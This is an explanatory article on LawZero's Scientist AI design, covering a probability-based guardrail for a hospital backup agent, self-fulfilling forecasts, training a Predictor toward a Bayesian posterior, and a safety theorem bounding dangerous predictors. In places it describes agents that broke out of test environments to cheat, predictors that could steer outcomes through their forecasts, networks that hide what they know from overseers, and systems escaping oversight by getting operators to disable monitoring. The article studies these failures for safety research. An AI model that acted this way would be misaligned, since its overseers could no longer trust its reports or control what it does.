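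Keeping a running total of risk can avoid much of this waste. Before each action, the guardrail adds the action's risk, given everything that has happened so far, and stops the agent if the total would exceed 1%. In the example, the first job adds 0.1%. If it succeeds, the drive is sound, and the remaining jobs add nothing. The limit holds even if the agent chooses each action based on earlier results, because the probability of harm equals the average, over possible runs, of the total added up to the first harm (or to the end, if there is none). This average can't exceed 1% because the total never does.

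A running total of estimated risk is only as accurate as the estimates added to it. Suppose the agent repeatedly picks actions that the estimator gives a 0.01% chance of causing harm, when the real chance is 1%. After 100 actions, the running total is 1%, but the real chance that harm has occurred is about 63%.

Steps that are each harmless can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose the agent pauses copying to the hospital's second site on Monday because of a network upgrade. On Tuesday it deletes old snapshots to free up space. On Wednesday it proposes to move the live database to new disks, an operation that fails and destroys the data once in 1,000 times. Normally this does no lasting harm, because the hospital has other copies. If the guardrail judges each step as though everything else were in its usual state, all three look safe. Together they create a 0.1% chance of losing the records,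 which is 100,000 times the limit per action.

A guardrail that accounts for the history would block Wednesday's move. But if the old disks are wearing out, leaving the database where it is may also be dangerous, so by Wednesday there may be no safe option. To prevent this, the guardrail has to account on Monday for what the agent is likely to do on Tuesday and Wednesday, which means the risk of a step depends on the agent's whole policy.

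### A limit per answer and a limit for the deployment

The 2026 safety argument for Scientist AI has two limits. The guardrail limits how much each answer may raise the log-odds of harm. The other limit applies to the whole deployment and compares the log-odds of harm under the guarded system with those under a system that never answers.

A deployment can exceed its limit even if every answer stays within its own. Suppose each answer may raise the log-odds of a harm by just under 0.1, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1. If 100 answers each do this, starting from where the last one left off, they multiply the odds by about 22,000. That would raise the probability of the harm from one in a million to about 2%.

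The increases in risk from individual answers may not even add up to the total increase. Suppose two technicians at different sites each ask whether they can take their copy of the records offline. Saying "yes" to one of them is harmless as long as the other copy keeps running. If the guardrail evaluates each question without information about the other, it finds no increase in risk from either "yes", although together the two answers lead to both copies being offline. The formal definition makes the history of earlier queries optional, but the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the surrounding software has to supply that history.

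Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the gap. Their argument needs the guarded deployment to stay within the overall limit even if the Predictor matches the Bayesian posterior perfectly. They call this an additional system-level assumption, and it does not follow from the rule for single answers. Anyone who deploys such a system has to check that assumption for the particular harm and use, and show how the effects of single answers combine.

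For a deployment of limited length, one proposal is to divide the overall limit on the increase in the odds of harm among the answers, either equally or by keeping a running account of how much has been used. Equal division can require extreme precision. If a million answers together may at most double the odds of harm, each may raise them by only about 0.7 parts in a million. The guardrail would have to detect that difference between two estimates of a rare event. Errors that affect both estimates in the same proportion cancel out, but a 1% error in just one would be more than 10,000 times the allowed increase.

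Accounts that restart with each episode remain future work. Restarting makes sense only if an episode's effects end with it. If a system were allowed to double the odds of harm every week and the effects lasted, it could multiply the odds by 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, in a year without exceeding any week's limit. Deployments in which several Predictors interact are also an open problem.

### Predictions that change what they predict

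So far the true risks have not depended on the estimates. But people and machines act on forecasts, which can change the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their framework, each predictive model leads to its own distribution of data once people start acting on it. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it brings about itself. Retraining it on those data would then leave it unchanged. For a single published probability p, let f(p) be the real probability of the event after publication. The fixed-point condition is

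> p = f(p).

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) points out that the two conditions are equivalent for strictly proper scores such as the Brier score.

If the real probability responds only mildly to the forecast, there is exactly one fixed point. Suppose publishing a forecast p makes the real probability f(p) = 2% + p ÷ 2. A forecast of 2% leads to a real probability of 3%. Publishing 3% leads to 3.5%, and repeating this approaches 4%, where the forecast is correct. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is suitably well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. For a single probability and the Brier score, this means that any change in the forecast must change the real probability by at most a fixed fraction of that change.

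Stronger reactions can create several fixed points. Suppose the hospital publishes the probability that its backup system will be overloaded tonight. If the forecast is below 50%, the departments carry on as usual and the real probability is 20%. If the forecast is 50% or more, they all rush to save their files first, and the real probability rises to 99%. Both 20% and 99% are fixed points. Whichever one the hospital publishes will be calibrated, so the hospital cannot use calibration to tell which is better.

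Scoring the forecasts after publication makes the problem worse. The expected Brier penalty is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A system that learned to minimise this penalty would cause an overload by announcing one. Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, compares stable models to echo chambers, since the data they generate never contradict them.

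There may also be no fixed point. Suppose an action causes harm 5% of the time when it runs, and a guardrail blocks anything it rates at 1% or more. If the estimate is 1% or more, the action is blocked and the real risk is 0%, but if the estimate is lower, the action runs and the real risk is 5%. No estimate of the overall probability of harm is therefore correct. If the hospital kept retraining its estimator on the outcomes, the estimate would alternate between 5% and 0%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. This happens because the real risk jumps at the threshold. A continuous f always has at least one fixed point.

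### Released answers as interventions

The guardrail in the last example needs to estimate the probability of harm if the action runs, which is 5% whatever the guardrail then decides. In the notation of causal models, this is P(H | do(run)), where "do" means that someone sets a variable from outside rather than learning its value. Setting a variable and learning its value can lead to very different probabilities. For example, learning that a careful engineer ran a script is evidence that the script is safe, but forcing the script to run is not.

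Bengio and colleagues treat the Predictor's released answers in the same way. The Predictor must be able to estimate an event's probability if the system releases a particular answer q. Supposing that the system releases q may change the probabilities of later events, but not beliefs about the past. For each q, the fixed data and prior then determine one posterior probability, so the Predictor's training target is not circular. The current training run also receives no feedback from what happens after release.

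The fixed-point problem comes up only when the scaffold, the ordinary software around the Predictor, decides what to release. Ideally, it releases an answer q that satisfies

> q = the Predictor's probability for the event if the system releases q.

In the overload example, the scaffold would find both 20% and 99%. Bengio and colleagues want it to choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm, which here is 20%. If no answer satisfies the condition, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest, but that forecast may still be quite inaccurate.

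*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* considers an alternative without any such preference. The system improves its forecast while treating the real probability as fixed, then updates that probability and repeats. If this process converges, it reaches a fixed point that depends on the starting forecast. In the overload example, starting at 40% leads to 20%, and starting at 60% leads to 99%. The system doesn't favour either outcome, but the hospital might get the bad one by accident. An audited rule seems better when people can agree on what counts as harm.

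The rule still depends on good estimates, and there may be many self-consistent forecasts to choose from. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Its chance of moving up equals the published forecast whenever that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is a fixed point. Publishing 75% for 1,000 steps moves the number up by about 500, and publishing 25% moves it down by about 500. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both cases. If forecasts were stored to ten binary digits, the scaffold would have about 500 self-consistent forecasts at every step. If it always released the one with the lowest estimated harm, the optimizer's curse would apply to the scaffold too, and its safety margin would have to account for the number of forecasts it chose from.

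## Training a predictor to approximate the posterior

All these rules for releasing forecasts depend on how good the Predictor's estimates are. No computer can calculate the exact posterior for something as complicated as the hospital's servers, so LawZero wants to train a neural network to approximate it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed this design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an alternative to AI agents that plan and act on their own. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues formulate the design mathematically and argue separately that the Predictor will be accurate and that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

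### From a sentence in a manual to a probability

Suppose the manual of the hospital's backup tool contains the sentence "The compact command leaves the archive intact." A language model trained on this text learns how likely one word is to follow another. The Predictor described in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* instead takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true, such as 5% for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". To learn this from text, it needs data that distinguish whether a statement is true from whether somebody wrote it.

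LawZero calls the step that separates them contextualization. It turns the sentence into a record such as "The vendor's manual stated in March 2024: The compact command leaves the archive intact." This record is true even if the command destroys the archive. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proved statements enter the data as plain facts. Contextualization also handles text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", by turning it into a statement that has a truth value, such as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'"

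*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claims, whereas the Predictor, trained on the same text in contextualized form, would only learn more about the people who make them. Similarly, an agent could not get a script approved merely by adding the comment "this script is safe", because the guardrail would treat the comment as something the agent wrote.

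The distinction between verified facts and communication acts seems unsettled. Bengio and colleagues want to record published scientific theories as communication acts, but they give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact. The distinction matters because the posterior treats every recorded fact as certain, so no later evidence could correct a false one. An entry in the hospital's monitoring log should probably read "the monitor reported no harm", which leaves open whether harm occurred. Bengio and colleagues have so far specified what contextualization must achieve but have given no algorithm for it.

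The manual's claim, X, now becomes a latent variable, meaning an unobserved one whose value the Predictor has to infer. Suppose the guardrail queries the probability of harm if the agent runs the command tonight. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that bear on the answer. If the query involves a source that asserted X, the Explainer has to include X. It might add V, that the hospital runs the version of the tool that the manual describes.

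The Explainer doesn't decide whether these statements are true. The Predictor gives their probabilities, say 99% for X and, independently, 90% for V. It also puts the probability of harm at 0.01% if both are true and 2% otherwise. The average is

> P(H) = 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.0001 + (1 − 0.99 × 0.90) × 0.02 ≈ 0.23%.

With dozens of hidden statements, there are too many combinations of truth values to go through, so the system draws truth values at random using the Predictor's probabilities and averages the harm probability over the draws. The Predictor can also answer directly in one pass, which is faster but may be less reliable. Bengio and colleagues compare a direct answer to judging a mathematical conjecture at a glance, without the proof sketch that might justify much more confidence.

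Random draws can miss rare harms, so the system would have to search for dangerous cases deliberately and then correct its estimates for overrepresenting them, as importance sampling does.

By the law of total probability, a perfectly consistent Predictor would reach the same total whatever the Explainer proposed. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that the Explainer, which they call the generator, need not meet the same safety standards as the Predictor, and may produce misleading arguments as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally. But this holds only to the extent that the Predictor is consistent. If its answers depend on how a question is broken down, as in the earlier script example, the Explainer's choice of breakdown can influence what the guardrail allows. Bengio and colleagues accept that a trained Predictor will never be perfectly consistent.

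### What the training aims for

Training adjusts the Predictor to reduce an objective J, a number that measures how far its answers are from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues require that

> J = 0 if every answer equals the posterior probability, and J > 0 otherwise.

They intend to get such an objective by penalising inconsistencies, as in Richardson's work, but don't give a formula. Since consistent answers can still be wrong, the objective also has to tie them to the prior and the data.

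The latent variables let the Predictor learn about claims that nobody has checked. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability for X, and expects a manual to assert X with probability 90% if X is true and 20% if X is false. It then gives the record of the manual asserting X a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. Since the manual did assert X, Bayes' rule raises the probability of X to 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 82%. Training on the record can therefore change the Predictor's answer about X, even though X never appears in the data as a fact. Training only on observed statements, without latent variables, would not provide this signal.

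In this framework, an honest Predictor approximates the posterior. Bengio and colleagues describe its answers as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". The answers depend only on the prior, the theories considered and the data, not on anything that might happen after their release. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. If the manual is mistaken and no other record contradicts it, the posterior will favour a false claim, and so will the Predictor. The Predictor is also calibrated only in the sense that a Bayesian expects their own forecasts to be calibrated, and Dawid's critics pointed out that this expectation may not match what happens.

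Training the Predictor to be honest doesn't make it care about people. LawZero says the training is meant to produce neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but it doesn't produce a saint. The Predictor may correctly forecast that an action violates a moral principle, but the guardrail has to stop the action.

### Epistemic caution

For a guardrail, the most dangerous error is a confident answer that the data don't support. Bengio and colleagues define epistemic caution to exclude such errors. For a chosen level ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if

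Either the predictor's answer is below ρ/2 but the posterior is above ρ, or its answer is above 1 − ρ/2 but the posterior is below 1 − ρ.

If ρ is 2%, an answer of 0.5% is a failure when the posterior probability is 3%. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of deployment questions on which it fails goes to zero as training continues.

This definition doesn't require the Predictor to be informative. A Predictor that always answers 50% never fails, because it never gives a confident answer. At a ρ of 2%, answering 5% when the posterior is 100% isn't a failure either. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action in both cases, so the definition covers the error that matters most for safety. But the Predictor would also need some other guarantee of accuracy to be useful.

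The proof that training leads to epistemic caution starts from an assumption about convergence. It says that there is a margin d, shrinking to zero as training continues, such that the share of deployment questions on which the answer misses the posterior by more than d also goes to zero. The rest takes two steps:

1. If the answer is below ρ/2 and the posterior is above ρ, they differ by more than ρ/2. The same is true at the other end of the scale.
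2. Once d has fallen below ρ/2, every failure is therefore an error larger than d, and by assumption the share of such errors goes to zero.

The result is little more than a special case of the assumption. If the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior, confident answers far from it must become rare.

The assumption includes no rate of convergence, and the hospital would need a very small margin. To make answers below 10⁻⁸ rare when the posterior is above 2 × 10⁻⁸, the hospital has to set ρ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ and wait until d is below 10⁻⁸.

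The assumption also requires the mix of deployment questions to stay fixed while the Predictor keeps improving, but an agent can change that mix through what it proposes.

### From an estimate to an interval

If someone knows the margin, it can turn a single answer into a range for the posterior. Suppose an answer is within d of the posterior. Then

> answer − d ≤ posterior ≤ answer + d.

With a margin of 0.3 percentage points, an answer of 0.4% means the posterior is between 0.1% and 0.7%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit can allow the action. If the answer is 0.8%, the posterior could be as high as 1.1%, and the guardrail should block the action. The bound may fail for a small share of questions. If that share is 1% and the guardrail checks a million actions a year, about 10,000 answers are outside the margin, and the hospital doesn't know which.

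Bengio and colleagues point out that the Predictor could also judge statements about the posterior itself, such as "Given these data and this prior, the probability of harm tonight is below 1%." Whether harm will occur is uncertain, but this statement is a mathematical claim that is either true or false, like a claim about a distant digit of π. The same is true when the probability concerns something unobservable, such as whether an administrator intends to delete the archive. Any doubt about such statements comes from limited computation, so with enough of it the Predictor should settle nearly all of them.

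The obstacle is measuring the margin between the Predictor's answers and the posterior, because nobody can compute the posterior except in toy problems like the exploding bandit. Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying this error to future work and suggest training a separate estimator for it, but that estimator would need a margin of its own. Even a perfectly known margin would only relate the answer to the posterior, and would not cover the chance that the manual and everyone who relied on it were wrong.

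### Which steps are proved

Bengio and colleagues reserve the words "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow from their stated definitions and requirements. The main steps of the accuracy argument have the following status:

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Some correct causal model is among those considered (realizability) | Required | Models can be programs or texts of any length |
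| The posterior is the objective's only minimum | Required | No formula for the objective yet |
| Factual variables are central to the best explanations of the data | Assumed | Facts cause beliefs, and one fact can explain many reports |
| The Predictor interprets statements as people intend | Assumed | Language models' skills, and agreement with related evidence |
| Answers converge on the posterior for deployment questions | Assumed | Enough training |
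| The Predictor becomes epistemically cautious | Proved | Follows from the convergence assumption |
| Statements that the data settle get the right answer in the limit | Proved | Needs informative data and unlimited computation |
| The Predictor is accurate overall | Argued | Combines the steps above |

The objective's unique minimum supports the convergence assumption but doesn't prove it. The answers would converge if training brought J to zero, but a network may be too small to represent the posterior, or training may stall before J gets close to zero. The proposition about statements that the data settle has the same gap, because its proof assumes that enough computation brings the Predictor to the posterior.

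Realizability looks easier to defend here than for the hospital's short list of theories, because the models may use natural language, mathematics and code of any length, and each gets a prior weight above zero. Bengio and colleagues argue that every known scientific theory could be expressed in this way. However, the correct model's prior is again small. If it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, Bayes' rule ensures that the posterior predictive's total expected loss over all future observations exceeds the correct model's by at most 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693 nats.

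For common events, that limit guarantees fast learning. But underestimating a one-in-a-million hazard a thousandfold uses up only about 0.000006 nats of the limit per observation, so the limit allows the exact posterior to make this error for more than 100 million observations, or a century of the agent's actions. A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would make the same error.

Another requirement is that whatever produces future events also produced some past events. Bengio and colleagues justify this by the constancy of natural laws, which seems reasonable for disks and cables. It is less helpful for a software update that can lose records in a way no earlier version could, because the data may contain nothing from which to learn the new failure, even though the laws of physics haven't changed.

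### Learning what is true from what people say

Most of the available text about the compact command comes from manuals, support tickets and forum posts. One objection is that the Predictor would rarely see plain factual statements in such a field and might not learn what they mean there. Bengio and colleagues reply that the required latent variables give it constant practice, since it has to estimate whether each claim in the data is true. They also expect facts to become central to its explanations, because one fact can account for many reports from people who never met.

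The manual is an example of how this could work and how it could fail. With the probabilities used above, each independent source that reports X multiplies the odds of X by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. Starting from even odds, three independent reports raise the probability of X to about 99%, the figure in the earlier calculation. If the other two writers copied the manual, there is only one independent report, so the probability is 82%, and the estimated risk of running the command rises from 0.23% to 0.53%. Dates and author names in the records help the Predictor tell whether the reports are independent or copied.

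A shared mistake is harder to detect. People report what they believe, so "the experts believe X" predicts their reports at least as well as "X is true". The data can distinguish these two explanations only if they include something other than opinion, such as a measurement of the archive after the command has run. Bengio and colleagues expect that a variable with the wrong meaning would fit badly with the many paraphrases, contradictions and measurements related to it. That is plausible for the shape of the Earth, where the evidence is plentiful and varied, but there may be no measurements of a rare failure in one backup tool.

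Bengio and colleagues describe these assumptions as empirical premises that anyone building a real system has to test. One test is to ask about the same claim in both forms, "X" and "someone said X", and check that the answers differ where they should. Other tests check whether the answer stays the same when the question is paraphrased or translated, and whether the Predictor is accurate about facts in fields where its training data is mostly reports.

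Moral claims raise a different difficulty, because philosophers disagree about whether they can be true or false. Contextualization doesn't require settling this, since everyone can accept that a certain person said "torture is wrong". But Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the Predictor converges on moral truth. So a hospital that defines H as "an unacceptable outcome" would get weaker support from the argument than one that defines it as the permanent loss of patient records.

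### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network's answers may not reflect all the information it encodes. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of ARC posed this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a network's activations encode that a script will destroy the archive and hide the damage. The people who check its answers during training would not notice such damage, so the network might learn to predict what they would conclude and answer that the archive is fine.

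In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that today's language models answer as some persona would, whatever they may represent internally. He presented Scientist AI as a way to query what the model represents as true. The Predictor uses the same language for hidden facts as for observed ones, so a user can ask about X directly rather than ask what an expert would say about it.

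Bengio and colleagues add that the Explainer must put its hidden statements into words, and that the probabilities of these statements feed into the final answer. If a chain of reasoning looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities along the chain will be inconsistent, and the objective penalises this. An auditor can also read the chain. If the best explanation of some data involves a person or program with hidden aims, the chain should include that explanation.

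They say that this only partly solves the problem. A network could hold information that it cannot express as a statement, or that never appears in the Explainer's proposals. Epistemic caution doesn't rule this out either, because a Predictor whose hidden layers already encoded that a script was faulty could answer "50%" without violating the definition. Direct answers skip the Explainer, so an auditor has no chain to read. And the penalty for an inconsistent chain may be tiny if the inconsistency concerns a rare harm, as it is with Richardson's loss.

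According to Bengio and colleagues, the safety theorem doesn't require a full solution because it counts dangerous patterns of answers regardless of what causes them. The accuracy argument is more vulnerable because it depends on the words in a query referring to the archive itself, and ordinary training data may never distinguish the archive from what people believe about it.

### Working with an approximate posterior

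The last objection is that exact Bayesian inference is infeasible and the data are finite. Bengio and colleagues don't dispute this, and their accuracy claims apply only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. Short of that limit, they rely on the Explainer to reduce errors, on safety margins, and on the guardrail to abstain when uncertainty is large. This is a sensible way to run a guardrail, but the problem of the unknown margin remains, because a badly trained Predictor may be wrong without signalling any uncertainty.

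*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) reports an experiment, unconnected with LawZero, that shows both the promise and the current scale of such approximations. The method maintains a small population of hypotheses written in plain English. A language model uses each hypothesis to make predictions, and a second model proposes revisions after seeing the errors. In one version, the algorithm always keeps a revision that fits the data at least as well and sometimes keeps a worse one. Another version gives more weight to hypotheses that fit better. The final prediction combines the whole population.

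In one of Zhang and colleagues' seven tasks, the hidden rule was that a label is 1 exactly when the sum of a number's digits is even. The version that weights hypotheses by evidence found the rule in every run and scored 100%. When five separately trained hypotheses voted with equal weight, average accuracy was 67.2%, because hypotheses with the wrong rule outvoted the right one. A person can also read the hypotheses that survive the weighting.

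The method doesn't sample from the exact posterior. The prior probability that a language model gives to a whole hypothesis is infeasible to compute, so Zhang and colleagues leave it out when deciding whether to keep a revision. They describe the result as close to the posterior but don't measure how close. A small population of hypotheses also can't represent small probabilities. If 100 equally weighted hypotheses each predict either harm or no harm, the lowest estimate above zero is 1%.

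Training cost is another practical worry. The guarantees depend on contextualized training data, so Bengio and colleagues rule out starting from an existing language model, though they think fine-tuning one could provide useful evidence about the method. They argue, but have not tested, that the contextualized format needn't reduce a model's abilities, because it keeps all the information in the original text. One could even recover ordinary next-word predictions by asking for the probability of statements like "the next word in this document is 'intact'".

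Bengio suggested that Scientist AI might turn out more capable than current models. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small changes to what they already do. His paper came out three months later, so the first explanation no longer applies, but a company would still want to see a working system.

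### LawZero's progress and funding

The July 2026 paper reports no experiments, but Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales. In related experiments published by LawZero, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations, often with perfect accuracy. Those experiments used existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, so they don't test whether a Predictor can approximate a posterior.

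LawZero plans to build a guardrail for other companies' agents first. Bengio told Wiblin that the next step would be an agent built on the same principles. It would choose actions by using the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. Such an agent would search for actions with favourable estimates, and the optimizer's curse is most harmful in that kind of search.

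LawZero started small by the standards of AI companies. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that it had US$30 million at its launch in June 2025 and more than US$35 million by that August. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

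LawZero may now receive much more funding. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to its work. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help set up a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

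That funding should pay for serious tests of contextualization and of the Predictor's accuracy, though probably not for a model that competes with the strongest commercial ones. In April, Wiblin estimated that training Scientist AI at that scale would cost billions. He also reported that critics worry it could arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are advancing so quickly.

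## The probability that training yields a dangerous predictor

Any Predictor that LawZero deploys will make errors, because the argument for its accuracy applies only in the limit of infinite training. Scattered errors would make the guardrail less reliable, but errors that together led the Predictor to underestimate the risk of every step in some harmful plan would be much worse. Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced their paper on 2 July, calls the result a formal safety case.

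### What makes a Predictor dangerous

A Predictor is dangerous if the guarded system built on it would give answers that raise the log-odds of the harm H by more than the limit for a whole deployment. Suppose the limit lets the odds double. If the probability of H is one in a million when the system gives no answers and five in a million when it does, the odds rise fivefold and the Predictor is dangerous.

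Both probabilities come from the posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count. The calculation raises very small probabilities to a fixed minimum, which keeps the log-odds finite. If that minimum were 10⁻⁶, a rise from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ would count as no rise.

Bengio and colleagues exclude human misuse and honest, uncoordinated mistakes. Their definition of a dangerous predictor does not depend on what caused the errors, but their argument that the probability is low covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. Their examples include a system that escapes human oversight, perhaps by persuading its operators to disable monitoring, and one that concentrates money or political power in a single actor.

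The hospital's harm event does not fit this description well. A single command can wipe the archive, so one low estimate may be enough to cause the harm. If 1% of Predictors make that error and the command is likely to come up, about 1% are dangerous, and an argument about coordination cannot lower that figure.

### The theorem and its proof

Training starts from random weights and usually processes the data in random order, so each run yields a different Predictor. The theorem's probability is the share of runs that would yield a dangerous one.

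To bound it, Bengio and colleagues group Predictors by the training objective J, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Each group is a loss band, such as all Predictors with J between 0.30 and 0.31. The bound depends on two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are still random.
- C_bad limits how much training may raise that fraction. In every band and at every training step, the fraction must be at most C_bad times what it was in the same band before training.

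The theorem is then

> P(the Predictor is dangerous after t training steps) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof adds up the bands:

> P(dangerous) = sum over bands of P(band) × P(dangerous | band)
>
> ≤ sum over bands of P(band) × C_bad × R_shell
>
> = C_bad × R_shell.

The second line follows from the definitions of the two numbers, and the third follows because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

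If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, at most one run in a million yields a dangerous Predictor. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at or above that value, which is 1/R_shell. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, which is a weak condition. If every band starts with one dangerous Predictor in a billion, a C_bad of a billion always satisfies it, because the fraction of dangerous Predictors can't exceed 1. The theorem is useful only if someone can show that the product of R_shell and C_bad is small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

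The product can also be far too pessimistic, because it may combine the worst values from two different bands. Suppose the initial fraction of dangerous Predictors is 10⁻³ in a high-loss band that training soon leaves. In the low-loss band where all runs end, the initial fraction is 10⁻¹² and training raises it a millionfold. The true probability at the end is 10⁻⁶, but the theorem's bound is 10⁶ × 10⁻³ = 1,000. An appendix to the paper gives a version of the bound that avoids this problem by treating each band separately.

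Both versions apply to each training step separately. If a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints during training and deploys one of them, the chance that it is dangerous could be up to 1,000 times the bound, unless the analysis also covers how the developer chooses the checkpoint.

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that doesn't require this assumption. If the Predictor converges on the posterior, and a system guarded by the exact posterior would stay within the deployment limit, then the real system's risk also ends up within that limit. This result covers only the end point of unlimited training. The main theorem is meant to cover the imperfect Predictors that finite training produces, which are the only ones anyone can deploy.

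### Training that ignores consequences

The main reason to expect a small C_bad is consequence-invariance, the rule that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. LawZero illustrates the danger of such rewards with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. If training rewarded a Predictor for the accuracy of its published forecasts, the Predictor might learn to do something similar.

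Current AI agents do train on consequences. In a series of incidents in 2026, agents broke out of their test environments to cheat on tasks. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces such behaviour to two sources. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then makes behaviour that earned rewards more likely, and the models keep behaving as if rewards were still coming. Scientist AI's contextualized data should remove the first source, and its consequence-invariance should remove the second. The incidents are good evidence that these training methods cause problems, but they don't show that a system trained without these methods would be free of goals.

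The rule applies to the objective, the network's updates and the choice of which version to keep. It even forbids some selection for safety. If LawZero installed five versions at five hospitals and kept the one whose hospital lost the fewest records, it would be choosing a Predictor by its effects, and might choose the one that best hid its losses. LawZero could add the five hospitals' records to the data for a later training run, as long as it treated them like any other observations.

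Consequence-invariance doesn't stop the Predictor from forecasting the effects of its own answers, though Fornasiere and colleagues write that making these forecasts accurate is an open problem.

The rule covers only a single training run. If a company drops the versions its customers dislike and develops the others further, the effects of deployment influence which Predictors it keeps, even though each training run follows the rule.

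### The random-walk example

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, using shuffles that rearrange the possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if applying any such shuffle to the question and its context leaves its answer unchanged. The exact posterior has this property, because it depends only on the prior and the data, and a shuffle changes neither.

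They illustrate the definition with the number from the earlier example that moves up or down by one at each step, with a chance of moving up equal to the published forecast between 25% and 75%. Swapping up and down turns every possible future into its mirror image. If the prior treats the two alike, a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

> P(up | the number is z) = 1 − P(up | the number is −z).

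A Predictor trying to steer the number to +10 would publish 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. At 5 it would publish 75%, so at −5 the equation would require 25%, which pushes the number further from 10. So no consequence-invariant Predictor can steer towards +10 from both sides.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the mirror symmetry in this example doesn't prevent a Predictor from steering towards a target that is its own mirror image. The Predictor can steer the number towards zero by publishing 25% when the number is above zero and 75% when it is below, and still satisfy the equation. It can also do the reverse and drive the number away from zero, which would be harmful if harm meant straying too far in either direction.

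The second limit is that the protection depends on how many symmetries the world has and whether the Predictor's language can express them. The paper calls this a critical caveat but doesn't analyse it. It seems serious in the hospital example, because losing the patient records has no obvious symmetric counterpart. Swapping "lost" and "kept" is not a valid shuffle when the prior gives them different probabilities.

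A trained Predictor will also make lopsided errors, so the paper requires consequence-invariance only of the training process, which must treat a Predictor and its shuffled version alike. Such training could still produce a Predictor that steers towards +10, but if the random starting weights have no bias either way, it would produce one that steers towards −10 equally often.

Bengio and colleagues admit that this requirement is strong and hard to test from outside. They argue that an objective that rewards preferred futures would violate it, but exactly how the requirement relates to the plain rule against rewarding effects is still an open question. The theorem's proof uses neither the requirement nor the rule. Both only make it plausible that training does not directly favor dangerous Predictors, and that any increase in their share would therefore be accidental.

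### Ten thousand errors or one

A small C_bad isn't enough if dangerous Predictors are common to begin with. To suggest how rare they may be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm event is severe psychological harm to many initially healthy users. They suppose that this would take 100 users, with 100 replies to each that the guardrail wrongly accepts. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

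> 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

But a single misjudgement could cause all of these errors. Suppose a Predictor treats gradual flattery as harmless. It will then accept a flattering reply on the first turn and on the hundredth, with every user. If 1% of Predictors make this misjudgement, the fraction that make all the errors is about 0.01. Even if only one in a million makes it, the fraction is at least 10⁻⁶, however small the product of the error probabilities would be if the errors were independent.

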